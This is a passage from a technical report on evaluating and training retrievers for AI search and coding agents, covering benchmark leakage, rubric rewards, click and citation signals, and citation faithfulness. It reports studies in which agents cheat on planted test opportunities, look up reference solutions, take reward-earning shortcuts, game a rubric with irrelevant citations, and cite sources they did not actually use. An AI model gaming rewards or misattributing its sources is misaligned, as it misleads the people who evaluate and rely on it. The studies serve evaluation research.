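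Telling the agents not to cheat often reduced cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it. The rate also depended on the software that connects a model to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time with its maker's software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative, averaged across all categories but one. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

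This form of gaming is hard for a retrieval team to spot because it looks like very good retrieval. The agent searches, opens one highly relevant document and passes every test. A retriever trained on such runs would learn to find reference solutions. Phan and colleagues point out that looking up an existing solution is appropriate for many ordinary requests. The cold-store company, for example, would want its assistant to reuse an old repair. But success with an existing fix is poor evidence that the assistant can help with faults nobody has fixed yet.

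### Merged and surviving code

A company can wait for stronger evidence than a test result, such as whether a project's maintainers accept a change or whether the new code is still there some months later.

Maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). That estimate is adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI contributions. Not all of the rejected patches are wrong, since a maintainer can refuse working code for its style. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, so METR does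 not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do.

Code survival is easier to measure because a program can follow each line through a project's history. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 accepted changes in 215 open-source projects. With each change weighted equally, lines attributed to AI agents were modified at a rate 17% lower than human-written lines of the same age (a hazard ratio of 0.83). The ratio for Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, was 0.95, which is not a clear difference from human-written lines.

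The result depends heavily on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, from November 2026, again finds that code from human-supervised assistants lasts longer than human code in the same projects, with a ratio of 0.717, but mostly because of GitHub Copilot. For Devin, none of 22 analyses within projects found a difference. But with only 31 projects to compare, they could detect only ratios below 0.32 or above 3.13, so Devin's code might be modified twice as fast as human code without these analyses detecting it.

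Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality. Developers rewrite good code when a product changes and leave bad code alone when nobody uses it or everyone is afraid to change it. The sixty-second timer would have survived for seven weeks, and perhaps longer if the next engineer had looked elsewhere for the fault. Survival is more useful in a randomised comparison, where both groups have similar projects and habits.

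### Cursor's test of semantic search

*Improving agent with semantic search*, by Heule, Jia and Jain, describes a retrieval comparison at Cursor, which sells an AI code editor. Cursor compared two groups of users whose agents ran on the same model. One group's agent could search by meaning, with a dense retriever, as well as by matching text, while the other's could only match text. Cursor also tested both set-ups offline, on questions about codebases with known answers.

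| Measure | Effect of adding semantic search |
|---|---|
| Offline accuracy in answering questions | Up 12.5% on average (6.5% to 23.5%, depending on the model) |
| Code retained, all codebases | Up 0.3% |
| Code retained, codebases of 1,000 files or more | Up 2.6% |

Without semantic search, users also made 2.2% more follow-up requests that expressed dissatisfaction.

Heule and colleagues say the live effects were small because the test covered every request, including many that don't need a search. If only one request in ten needed semantic search, for example, and it raised retention by 3% on those, the average rise would be 0.3%. The larger effect in big codebases fits this explanation, since text matching is more likely to miss something there.

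Dilution is probably only part of the explanation. The offline test measures whether the agent answered a question correctly, while retention also depends on how well it wrote the code and what the user did next. Extra text searches can also make up for the missing tool, so better retrieval could save time without changing the code the user keeps. The two percentages therefore measure different things, so their ratio is meaningless.

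All these figures come from Cursor, which published them without sample sizes or margins of error, so nobody outside the company can judge whether 0.3% is distinguishable from chance. Cursor also trains its retriever on records of agents' searches, which gives it a reason to want a signal from real use. Still, its report is more informative for including a modest live result alongside the flattering offline one.

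GitHub reports a very different pattern for a new retrieval model in its Copilot assistant. The average offline retrieval score rose by 37.6%, from 0.362 to 0.498, while the rate at which developers accepted suggested code rose by 110.7% for C# and 113.1% for Java. GitHub's account doesn't describe a randomised test, so something besides retrieval may also have changed, and it gives no figures for other languages. Developers can also delete code soon after accepting it. For these reasons, the doubled acceptance rate doesn't mean that GitHub's retriever improved more than Cursor's.

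### When the answer key is on the web

Outside programming, builders often use questions with one short correct answer. A program or a model judge compares the agent's answer with an answer key. This removes the problem of weak tests, because a wrong answer rarely matches the key. But an agent that searches the web may find the key, since many benchmarks are public.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three types of leak:

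- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search returns addresses that point to the benchmark, such as a site that hosts the dataset.
- Question-context leakage: a page contains the question's wording or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: a page contains both the question and its answer.

Metadata leaks were detected by matching web addresses against a list of patterns, and question leaks by measuring the longest stretch of text that a page shared with the question. A model judge checked for leaked answers. On one benchmark, it found 83.3% of the cases that people had identified and raised no false alarms.

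Their main experiment ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. The percentages of questions affected come from their counts:

| Benchmark | Questions | Any leak | Answer leaked | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
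| MMLU, medical | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE, medical | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

Leaked answers had a large effect when the agent found them. On MedQA, the agent held the correct answer at 8% of the steps where a leak occurred and at 90% of the steps that followed. Metadata leaks alone had no such effect, and on two benchmarks the agent did worse on questions with a metadata leak than on the rest. An address that points to a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the agent cheated or benefited.

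Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). This figure matches the gap between the agent's accuracy of 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those without any detected leak. The comparison assumes that the two groups are equally hard. Only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, which could have added at most two points. The rest of the gap must come from milder leaks or from a difference in difficulty. On MedMCQA, where answers leaked most often, leaving out the affected questions lowers accuracy from 87.3% to about 85%.

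A high leakage rate can also make little difference to the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99%, but it had scored 97% with search switched off, so search added at most two points. An operator who looked only at the 99% might credit retrieval with the whole result.

These are old or widely copied medical exams, so leaks are especially likely. Restricting search to respectable sources does not prevent every leak. Valyu, a commercial agent, had no leaks on the MedQA sample but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the medical abstracts that Valyu appears to search.

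Wang and colleagues recommend a closed collection for testing, full records of what agents search and open, and tighter control over who can copy a benchmark. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) applies the first idea to hard web questions by giving every agent the same fixed set of human-checked documents, some of them misleading. Testers can then change the retriever while keeping the agent and the collection constant.

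The cold-store company could create the same leak without using the web. If it tests its assistant on last year's tickets, and the collection includes the engineers' closing notes for those tickets, the retriever can return the recorded repair. For each test ticket, the company should hide everything written after that ticket was opened. Older tickets can stay, because the assistant would have had them at the time.

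### How a correct answer can reward a shortcut

An agent can also reach the right answer honestly but carelessly, and an outcome reward won't discourage it. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on questions that chain many facts together. One question leads from a fundraising body through a hospital, a city and a bus depot to a scenic road beside an international river, and asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained only on outcomes found the road and gave the correct answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. It earned the full reward even though it never identified the hospital or the fundraising body, and guessed in its reasoning that the city might be Ottawa, when it was Kingston.

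The shortcut works if the last few clues are enough to find the answer, but it fails when several candidates fit those clues and only the earlier clues can tell them apart. On a harder question about a spy who had helped a journalist with a novel, the same agent settled on an American columnist without identifying the spy, but the correct journalist was Australian.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues started with a 30-billion-parameter model that had learned to search by imitating good runs. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions. For each question the model made several attempts, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. During training, a run could use at most 64,000 tokens of context, which includes the model's reasoning and the pages it reads. They tested the agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure facts that are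 hard to find on the web, at that length and at twice that length:

| 30B agent | Accuracy at 64,000 tokens | Accuracy at 128,000 tokens | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 20.5% | 8.3 points |
| Outcome reward only | 16.0% | 18.9% | 2.9 points |
| Outcome and rubric rewards | 17.9% | 24.8% | 6.9 points |

With the outcome reward alone, the agent improved at the length it had trained on but got worse at longer lengths. A team that tested only at the training length would have missed the decline.

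The fall from 20.5% to 18.9% is small, and among the three other benchmarks, accuracy at the longer length fell on one and rose slightly on two. But the benefit of extra length shrank on all four after outcome-only training, which is stronger evidence that the agent had learned to stop early. The number of searches and other tool calls per run also declined as training went on. Runs that exceeded the length limit received no reward, which would encourage any agent to be brief. But the agent with the added rubric reward had the same limit, and after an early dip it made more and more tool calls.

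### Rewarding the steps as well

The rubric reward, which Zhang and colleagues call Citation-aware Rubric Rewards or CaRR, gives credit for establishing the facts along the way. Before training, a language model splits each question into single statements, with placeholders for the people, places or things that the agent must identify. One statement might be that hospital E2 later occupied the site of religious college E3. A model judge then scores each run in three steps:

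1. It checks which of the placeholders the final response names explicitly. A statement goes forward only if all of its placeholders have names.
2. It checks whether the pages cited in the response support each remaining statement, with those names filled in.
3. A program links each supported statement to the names it contains, starts from the final answer and keeps only the statements it can reach through these links.

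The rubric score r is the number of statements that survive all three steps divided by the number in the question. Let O be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for a run is then

R = (1 − α) · O + α · O · (r / r_max),

where r_max is the highest rubric score among the attempts at that question and α sets the weight of the rubric. Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.3. Suppose two attempts both give the correct answer, and one establishes four of ten statements while the other establishes eight, the most in the group. They earn 0.85 and 1. An outcome reward would give both 1, so training would have no reason to prefer the more careful run. A wrong answer earns 0 however well the agent documents it.

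The agent doesn't have to name the same people and places that the question's makers had in mind, as long as its cited pages support the statements. Zhang and colleagues counted at most 20 cited pages per response to stop the agent from adding sources until something matched.

Other parts of the design also turned out to be necessary. Zhang and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time with a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, and tested it at 128,000 tokens:

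| 4B agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1% | 16.6% | 44.3% | 46.0% |
| Outcome reward only | 14.7% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Full method | 17.5% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 50.2% |
| No check that names are explicit | 16.5% | 23.2% | 50.7% | 46.6% |
| No check that statements connect | 15.1% | 20.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% |
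| Rubric reward for wrong answers too | 13.3% | 14.0% | 40.3% | 40.8% |
| Rubric weight raised to 0.5 | 17.0% | 20.8% | 49.3% | 42.4% |

Without the connection check, the agent gamed the rubric by finding things that satisfied individual statements but had nothing to do with its answer. In the question about the road, for instance, an agent could identify a Paris hospital whose name means "God's guesthouse", cite a page about it and get credit for that clue.

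Giving the rubric reward to wrong answers reduced performance the most, leaving the agent worse than before reinforcement learning on all four benchmarks. Early in training, a group of attempts often contained few correct answers, so a wrong but well-documented attempt could score above the group's average, and training then made that attempt more likely. A higher rubric weight also reduced performance, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to training drawing the agent away from the main goal.

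The results support rewarding intermediate evidence, but some measurements are less independent than others. On BrowseComp questions that every 30B agent solved, the agent with the rubric reward established 5.2 of about ten statements, compared with 4.0 for the outcome-only agent, but it had been trained to raise that number. The gains in accuracy are better evidence, because a different model judged the final answers against the key. Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubric judge with people and found it about 95% accurate on whether pages supported a statement. However, they used ten runs from the agent before reinforcement learning, when it had not had a chance to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

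The method also needs questions that researchers have built from chains of linked facts, so that each link can become a statement. A support ticket doesn't come with a list of such statements. The cold-store company could write a general rule instead, for example that a diagnosis must identify what changed before the fault began and cite a document about that change. The assistant's answer about the watchdog timer would have failed this rule because it never explained why the nightly job had slowed down. But an agent trained on the rule might learn to cite any plausible-sounding recent change, and the engineers would have to check whether that change had caused the fault.

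## What users cite, click and copy

Users leave evidence about retrieved documents as they work. A lawyer cites a case found in a search, a researcher adds a paper to a reference list, an engineer links to a manual page, and almost everyone clicks on results. Each of these acts points to a particular document, unlike a passed test or a closed ticket.

### What each act costs

A click takes a second or two and mostly measures how promising the title looked. Staying on the page takes longer, but a long stay can also mean that the page is confusing or that the reader has stepped away. Copying a command suggests that the reader found something to use. Citing a source opens it to scrutiny, since colleagues can check a manual page that an engineer links to in her description of a change, and the other side can attack a case that a lawyer cites in court.

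An action that takes more effort is usually stronger evidence that a document was useful, because someone who got nothing from it has little reason to make the effort. This no longer holds when the action is mandatory. If the cold-store company required a link to the manual in every change description, engineers would link to whichever page was easiest to find.

Acts that demand more of the user, such as buying, are also rare. Mercari, a Japanese marketplace where people sell to each other, built a training set from visits in which the user tapped at least one recommended item. Users had tapped 30.8% of the items in the set, stayed for three seconds or more on 25.1%, and bought 1.28% within a week. Users left within three seconds after nearly a fifth of the taps, and there were 24 taps for every purchase.

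In *Problem Formulation over Feature Engineering*, Watanabe, Shido and colleagues describe three randomised tests of a model that re-orders the recommendations on Mercari's home page. Each group had between 2.1 and 2.9 million users, and the control group saw the recommendations in their original order.

| What the model learned from | Visits with a tap | Purchases per user |
|---|---|---|
| Taps | +5.1% | −12.6% |
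| Taps, with added image and text data | +9.2% | −18.6% |
| A scale from brief view to purchase | +17.6% | +19.2% |

Both models trained on taps favoured expensive items and items in bad condition, which people looked at but didn't buy. Giving the model more data about each item made it better at attracting taps and worse for sales. The third model learned from a five-level scale: 4 for a purchase, 3 for a "like" or a tap on a related item, 2 for expanding the description, 1 for a view of at least three seconds, and 0 for anything less.

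Mercari also made other changes in the third round, including to the retriever that supplied the candidates and the way the model compared items. Both groups in that round had the new retriever, so it can't explain the gain over the control group. The scale also did better in an offline comparison on identical data, with an nDCG for purchases of 0.743, compared with 0.719 after training on taps. Training on purchases alone scored highest on that measure, at 0.775, but was worst at predicting taps, and Mercari wanted to encourage browsing as well. Purchases made up only 1.28% of its 44.3 million training examples, but that was still over half a million. A company with a few hundred linked manual pages would have too few examples of its rarest signal to train on it this way.

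The purchase figures count only sales credited to this part of the home page, and no test ran longer than two weeks. Mercari's users were browsing, whereas someone searching for a particular fault may click more carefully.

### Citations as relevance labels

Researchers who build benchmarks favour citations as relevance labels because experts have already produced them in great numbers. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), a survey, gives the usual reasoning that if document B cites document A, then A is relevant to B, and if document C cites both, then A and B are relevant to each other. It warns against using the same citations as both label and input. For example, a search method that groups patents by their citations has an unfair advantage on a test that defines relevance by citation.

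The query can also contain the answer, because a paragraph of a judgment often names the case it relies on. *UK-PRBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of UK case law, replaces such references with placeholders. Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza (2026), in *LegalPincite*, remove them from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. Leaving citations and paragraph numbers in place raised one retriever's nDCG from 0.56 to 0.66 for finding the cited case, but lowered scores for finding the exact paragraph.

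Even with these clues removed, citations still miss relevant documents that the court could have cited but didn't. For part of the collection, two legal experts judged whether earlier paragraphs stated the same rule as the paragraph used as the query. They agreed on 409 relevant pairs, of which the court had cited only 78 (19%). A test based on citations alone would count the other 331 as wrong. The court may have known about them and left them out, since a judge needs only one or two authorities for a rule. The experts saw only the top ten results from one retriever, so there may be many more relevant pairs that the court didn't cite.

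*Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) probably has the same gap. At least half of its 46,069 queries have only one cited document in the collection, and every other patent counts as irrelevant. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026) tests searches for satellite data against the datasets that published papers cited. It acknowledges that researchers cite the datasets they used, not every dataset that would have worked, and that the test favours well-known products such as Landsat.

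### Why people cite what they cite

Many citations have little to do with the subject of the work that contains them. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026), a language model rated how relevant 9,204 cited works were to the 250 computer-science papers that cited them. It rated 51% as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the works in equally long lists from the two best automatic rankers.

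The comparison favours the rankers, because the judge rated works using only the titles and abstracts that the rankers had used to choose them. For example, a paper whose model was trained with Adam, a standard algorithm, should cite the Adam paper, even though Adam's abstract doesn't mention the citing paper's topic. Sahu and colleagues also didn't check the ratings against human ones. Many of the low-rated citations would be bad training examples for a retriever meant to find papers on a topic, even if they are good citations.

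Papers by the citing authors or their direct co-authors also made up 5.1% of citations, compared with about 2% of the best rankers' selections. These citations scored slightly above average for relevance, so favouritism doesn't explain the low ratings, though it could still displace equally relevant work by strangers.

Fame attracts citations too. *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong* surveyed thousands of authors about specific references they had made and found that they knew a cited paper's content less well when the paper was famous. The findings are preliminary, and authors may have read papers they remember poorly. In law, a case can become famous for reasons unrelated to its subject. *Case law retrieval* (2022) reports that many of the most cited cases in a Dutch network concern procedure, which can come up in any dispute.

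A citation may also express disagreement. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) classifies how later judgments treat earlier ones, with labels such as "Criticized by" and "Questioned by". A lawyer still needs to find a criticised case, so the citation is a fair sign of relevance but not of support. Many benchmarks don't record the difference. *VerbCL* (2021) points out that the reason for each citation is unknown in COLIEE, a legal search competition.

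Finer labels help with some of this. *MasterSet* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning papers, separately records whether the authors used the cited work as a baseline, how central it is, and whether they mention it at least three times. Counting mentions is an easy way to separate a passing reference from a work the authors relied on.

Actions that take effort, such as citing a document, can show that someone valued it, but they still depend on what that person happened to see. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every week. The order used to depend on when staff finished processing each paper, so it was effectively random. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues found in *It's Good to Be First* that the first paper on the list got 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations.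 The advantage was nearly as large for citations as for views, even though citing a paper takes far more effort than clicking on it.

A randomised trial found a similar effect on judges. The Irish Times (2022) reports that law students wrote 150 Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions, and that the researchers published a randomly chosen half. Judges were about 20% more likely to cite the cases whose articles were published. *User-generated content shapes judicial reasoning* reports that the effect appeared only in the High Court, which has a heavier caseload than the courts above it. According to MIT News, the effect was strongest for cases that supported the judge's argument. The extra citations may all have been apt, but if publicity alone can lead a judge to cite a case, a missing citation is weak evidence that a case was irrelevant.

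### Correcting clicks for position

Clicks have the same problem, but operators can at least measure it because the software records where each result appeared. Position bias is users' tendency to click higher-ranked results more often, whatever their quality.

Suppose engineers look at the first result 90% of the time and at the fifth only 30% of the time. Passage A, which always appears first, is useful for 20% of queries. Passage B, always fifth, is useful for 40%. If engineers click whatever they look at and find useful, 1,000 queries produce:

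- A: 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 180 clicks
- B: 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 120 clicks

Suppose result A gets 180 clicks at rank 1 and result B gets 120 at rank 5, even though B is twice as useful. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for rank by dividing each click by its propensity, the chance that the user looked at that rank. If the propensity is 0.9 at rank 1 and 0.3 at rank 5, a click at rank 5 counts three times as much as a click at rank 1. The corrected totals are 180/0.9 = 200 for A and 120/0.3 = 400 for B, which match their relative usefulness.

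Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, turned this into a training method. To score a candidate retriever, they add up the following over all recorded clicks:

(rank the candidate gives the clicked document) / (propensity of the rank where the user clicked)

The best candidate has the lowest total. Under certain assumptions, this total is provably equal, on average, to the one an operator would get if they knew every relevant document for every query. The method needs no labels for the documents that users ignored, and it works even if each query occurs only once.

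The propensities come from a small experiment that swaps the top result with a randomly chosen lower one. If a passage gets clicks on 18% of searches when it is first and 6% when it is fifth, users look at rank 5 a third as often as rank 1. Only this ratio matters, so the 90% figure is not needed.

Joachims and colleagues tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of clicks and a week of swaps. They then mixed results from the corrected retriever and one trained on raw clicks into a single list, and counted which retriever's results got more clicks. The corrected retriever won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. This is good evidence that the correction helped, although clicks were also the measure of success.

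### Where the correction fails

The proof assumes that users have some chance of looking at every relevant result, and that this chance depends only on rank. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) objects that existing methods treat everyone as one "average" user. Suppose half the engineers look at rank 5 on 60% of searches and the other half never do. The average is still 30%, but all the clicks at rank 5 come from the first half, and the correction counts them as if they represented everyone. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) proposes a second weight that varies by query.

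The correction also assumes that once people look at a result, its rank no longer affects whether they click. But they may trust the search engine and click the top result because it is at the top. If 20% of those who look at a useless passage click it at rank 1, but only 5% do so at rank 5, the correction makes it seem four times as useful at rank 1 as at rank 5. Joachims and colleagues prove that when mistaken clicks are equally likely at every rank, they don't change which retriever comes out best, given enough data.

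Large weights also make the result unstable. If users look at a rank only 1% of the time, one accidental click there counts as 100. Operators therefore often set a minimum propensity, called clipping, which adds some bias but makes the results more stable. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, training on raw clicks beat the unclipped correction when data were scarce. Underestimating a small propensity could also do a lot of harm, whereas overestimating it did little.

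The Chinese search engine Baidu released records of 1.2 billion search sessions. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) trained rankers on parts of this data with and without various corrections. They found strong position bias, and the corrections they could test on click prediction improved it. But the corrections did not consistently improve the rankings when judged by experts' relevance labels. On DCG, which is nDCG without the final division, their best click-trained model scored 8.48 without correction and 7.45 with inverse-propensity weighting. BM25, which used no clicks, scored 9.54, and a random order scored 6.69.

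These figures don't show that the corrected rankings were worse for users. Experts and users may want different things, as Bing found with "mahjong". The models had also learned from top-ten results, while the test included documents from much further down. Only 13% of the test queries appeared in the training data. Hager and colleagues limit their conclusion to this dataset.

### How early winners stay on top

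If the cold-store company retrains on raw clicks, passage A stays first because it has more clicks than passage B. After 12,000 queries, A leads B by 2,160 clicks to 1,440. The extra data makes the wrong ranking look better supported. A better new passage that starts at rank 5 faces the same disadvantage as B.

Citations can create a slower version of this loop. Rampisela and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have searched a legal database and cited whatever came first. A retriever trained on those citations would learn to rank the same paragraphs first for later judges.

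Weighting clicks helps B, but it can't help a passage at rank 40 that nobody sees, because that passage has no clicks to weight. A flawed model of user behaviour can also make the loop worse. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) shows that when a click model's errors are related to where the old retriever placed documents, training amplifies the bias. It recommends collecting randomised data where feasible.

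For example, the company could put a randomly chosen candidate first on 5% of searches. If the passage from rank 40 is shown first 50 times and is useful on 40% of those searches, it should get about 18 clicks, compared with 9 for a passage like A. However, some engineers will see a poor first result. Randomising a lower position affects them less, but it takes longer to produce the same number of clicks.

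In September 2015 the NBER began randomising the order of papers in each individual announcement email. Readers presumably still favour the papers listed first, but if the order differs between readers, the papers share that advantage. Learning from citations under this scheme would take years. Feenberg and colleagues had to leave the 2014 papers out of their citation analysis because few people had cited them yet.

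### Fake clicks

Anyone who benefits from a high rank can fake clicks by hand, with a script or by paying other people. Suppose a product team at the cold-store company gets credit for how often engineers use its manuals. Twenty fake clicks on one of its pages at rank 5 would count for as much as 60 real clicks at rank 1, because the correction for position multiplies fake clicks too. The proof about mistaken clicks doesn't cover fake ones, because it assumes that mistakes don't favour particular documents.

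Clipping limits how much one fake click can count for. The company can also count at most one click per person per query, which is easy in an internal tool where everyone logs in but much harder on a public website. Giving more weight to acts that are riskier to fake also helps, because a false link in a change description carries an engineer's name. These measures don't stop a team from writing more tempting titles. Those titles draw clicks from real people who have faults to repair, so the company would have to check whether they repaired them.

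### When readers see only an answer

When a search agent replies with a finished answer, users no longer have a list of results to click on. They can still copy part of the answer, ask a follow-up question or open a cited source. The agent's own behaviour can replace some of the lost clicks as a success signal, but in *Navigation-Informed Embeddings*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) audited the documents at which agents stopped searching and found that 26% lacked the correct evidence.

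Copying from an answer or opening its sources is harder to interpret than a click on a search result. An engineer who copies a command has endorsed the answer, but the company can trace the command to a passage only if the wording matches. She may open a source because the answer interested her or because it looked wrong. If she opens nothing, she may be satisfied, or she may have trusted a bad answer. Position bias may also remain if readers mostly open the first source cited.

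Lawyers still put effort into filing arguments, and engineers into describing their changes, but both can now paste a reference from the system's answer without opening the document. The citation then appears under a person's name but records the system's choice, so a retriever trained on it would be learning from its own output. The cold-store company could count only links to pages the engineer had opened before linking to them. That would have kept the assistant's suggestions she hadn't opened out of the training data, but not the watchdog chapter if she had read and believed it.

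## Citations the system writes itself

Because the assistant's own citations are easy to collect, a company might use them to measure quality or to train its retriever to rank cited passages higher.

A citation can be good or bad in four separate ways:

- Does the source exist?
- Does it support the sentence that cites it?
- Did the system use it to produce that sentence?
- Is it a good source?

The watchdog chapter exists and supports the assistant's claim about the timer. But the assistant may have generated the claim from its training and added the citation afterwards. The chapter comes from the company's own manual, which is normally a good source, though update 4.2 may have made it outdated. Even a citation that passes on all four counts can appear in an answer with the wrong diagnosis.

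### Citation precision and recall

Most tests of citations address only the second question. As *Evaluating Robustness of Generative Search Engine on Adversarial Factual Questions* (2024) defines them, citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Suppose the assistant's answer about the restarts had four sentences:

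| Sentence | Cites | Do the sources support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The watchdog timer restarts the controller when its program stops responding. | Chapter | Yes |
| It waits ten seconds before doing so. | Chapter, source file | Yes, each one does |
| The nightly job takes longer than that. | Source file | No, the file only sets the timer |
| A limit of sixty seconds will stop the restarts. | Nothing | No |

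Two of the four sentences have support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 75%.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter form of precision that counts a citation only if the statement would lose its support without it. Either citation in the second sentence could be removed, because the other would be enough, and the third sentence's citation supports nothing. Only the first sentence's citation counts, so precision falls to 25%. The strict version discourages padding but also penalises citing a second source that confirms the first, so a reported precision is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

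High citation precision doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), people rated answers from four search engines that reply in prose, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Answers from all four seemed fluent and helpful, but citation precision was inversely correlated with perceived usefulness. The paper suggests that some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which makes statements easy to support with citations but answers less helpful.

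There seems to be no direct replication with current engines. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) summarises related research in which more citations made an answer seem more credible, whether or not the sources supported it. Users' ratings are therefore a poor check on citations, and the number of citations is an even worse one.

### Citing after the fact

Whether citations are useful as training labels for a retriever depends on the third question, whether the system used the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it a "critical, unverified assumption" that a cited document influenced the statement beside it. A model can write an answer from memory, then search the retrieved passages for one that agrees and cite it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) named this post-rationalisation. It tested a commercial model, Command R+, by copying statements from the model's answers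 into other documents to see whether the model would cite those documents instead.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered each question from five passages and ended every sentence with one citation. A program then took four consecutive words from a sentence, added them to the end of a passage the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, citing an article about Ledger. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

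The citation moved in about one in eight cases across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions (14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1%), but in only 2.9% of cases on questions about other web pages. Without the added words, the input was identical to the original, so the citation never moved.

In another version of the test, the program added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The answer cited that passage 100% of the time without the added words and 79% to 90% of the time with them. The comparison matters because the 79% to 90% would look alarming on its own.

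Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. R-Search was slightly worse on all four datasets, though the difference was statistically significant on only one. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The agents also had to work from fixed passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches.

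A model may have used the original source even if its citation moves to the second passage. The added words do appear in that passage, so a model told to cite where its words appear could reasonably cite it. A citation that does not move may also have been an afterthought.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models use their sources. They replaced a number or date with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. An answer with the false value came from the passages, while one with the original value came from memory. Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation.

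These rates depend on the size of the change. One model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false date was two to five years out, and 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century out. An early version of the test left the original dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. The method covers only claims with a number that appears in both the answer and the passages.

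In ordinary use, checking whether a passage supports a claim can't reveal that the system wrote the claim from memory, because a true remembered fact and a good passage usually agree. Abbas and colleagues also report that a small support-checking model did no better than chance at separating claims written from memory from claims drawn from the passage. That result may be due more to the checker than to the method, since the edited passages in their test contradicted the remembered date and a competent checker should have noticed.

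Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages worked better. The best of these signals ranked a claim from memory above a claim from the passages about 79% of the time, but at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. It mostly detected whether the model could produce an answer without the passages, and models often follow the passage even when they can answer without it. One model could produce 220 of the values unaided, but followed the edited passage for 191 of those.

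Whether the answer cites a passage is therefore a noisy and biased label for training a retriever. Passages worded as the model would word them are more likely to be cited, so a retriever trained on citations could learn to return text that repeats what the model would have answered without it. The label also misses passages that would have changed the answer, such as the release note about the log files, which training would treat as a failure because it wasn't cited.

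Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test during training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the added words. However, they always put the words at the end of a passage, so an agent could escape the penalty by learning to ignore the last line.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

Other teams reward citations directly. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter search agent to write long reports with citations. These reports have no short answer to check against a key. CaRR could withhold credit for citations when the final answer was wrong, but DR Tulu's reward lacks this safeguard and relies on a model judge throughout.

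For its citation reward, the judge splits a report into claims and gives each claim *c* two scores:

- r(c), for support: 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't.
- p(c), for relevance: 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not.

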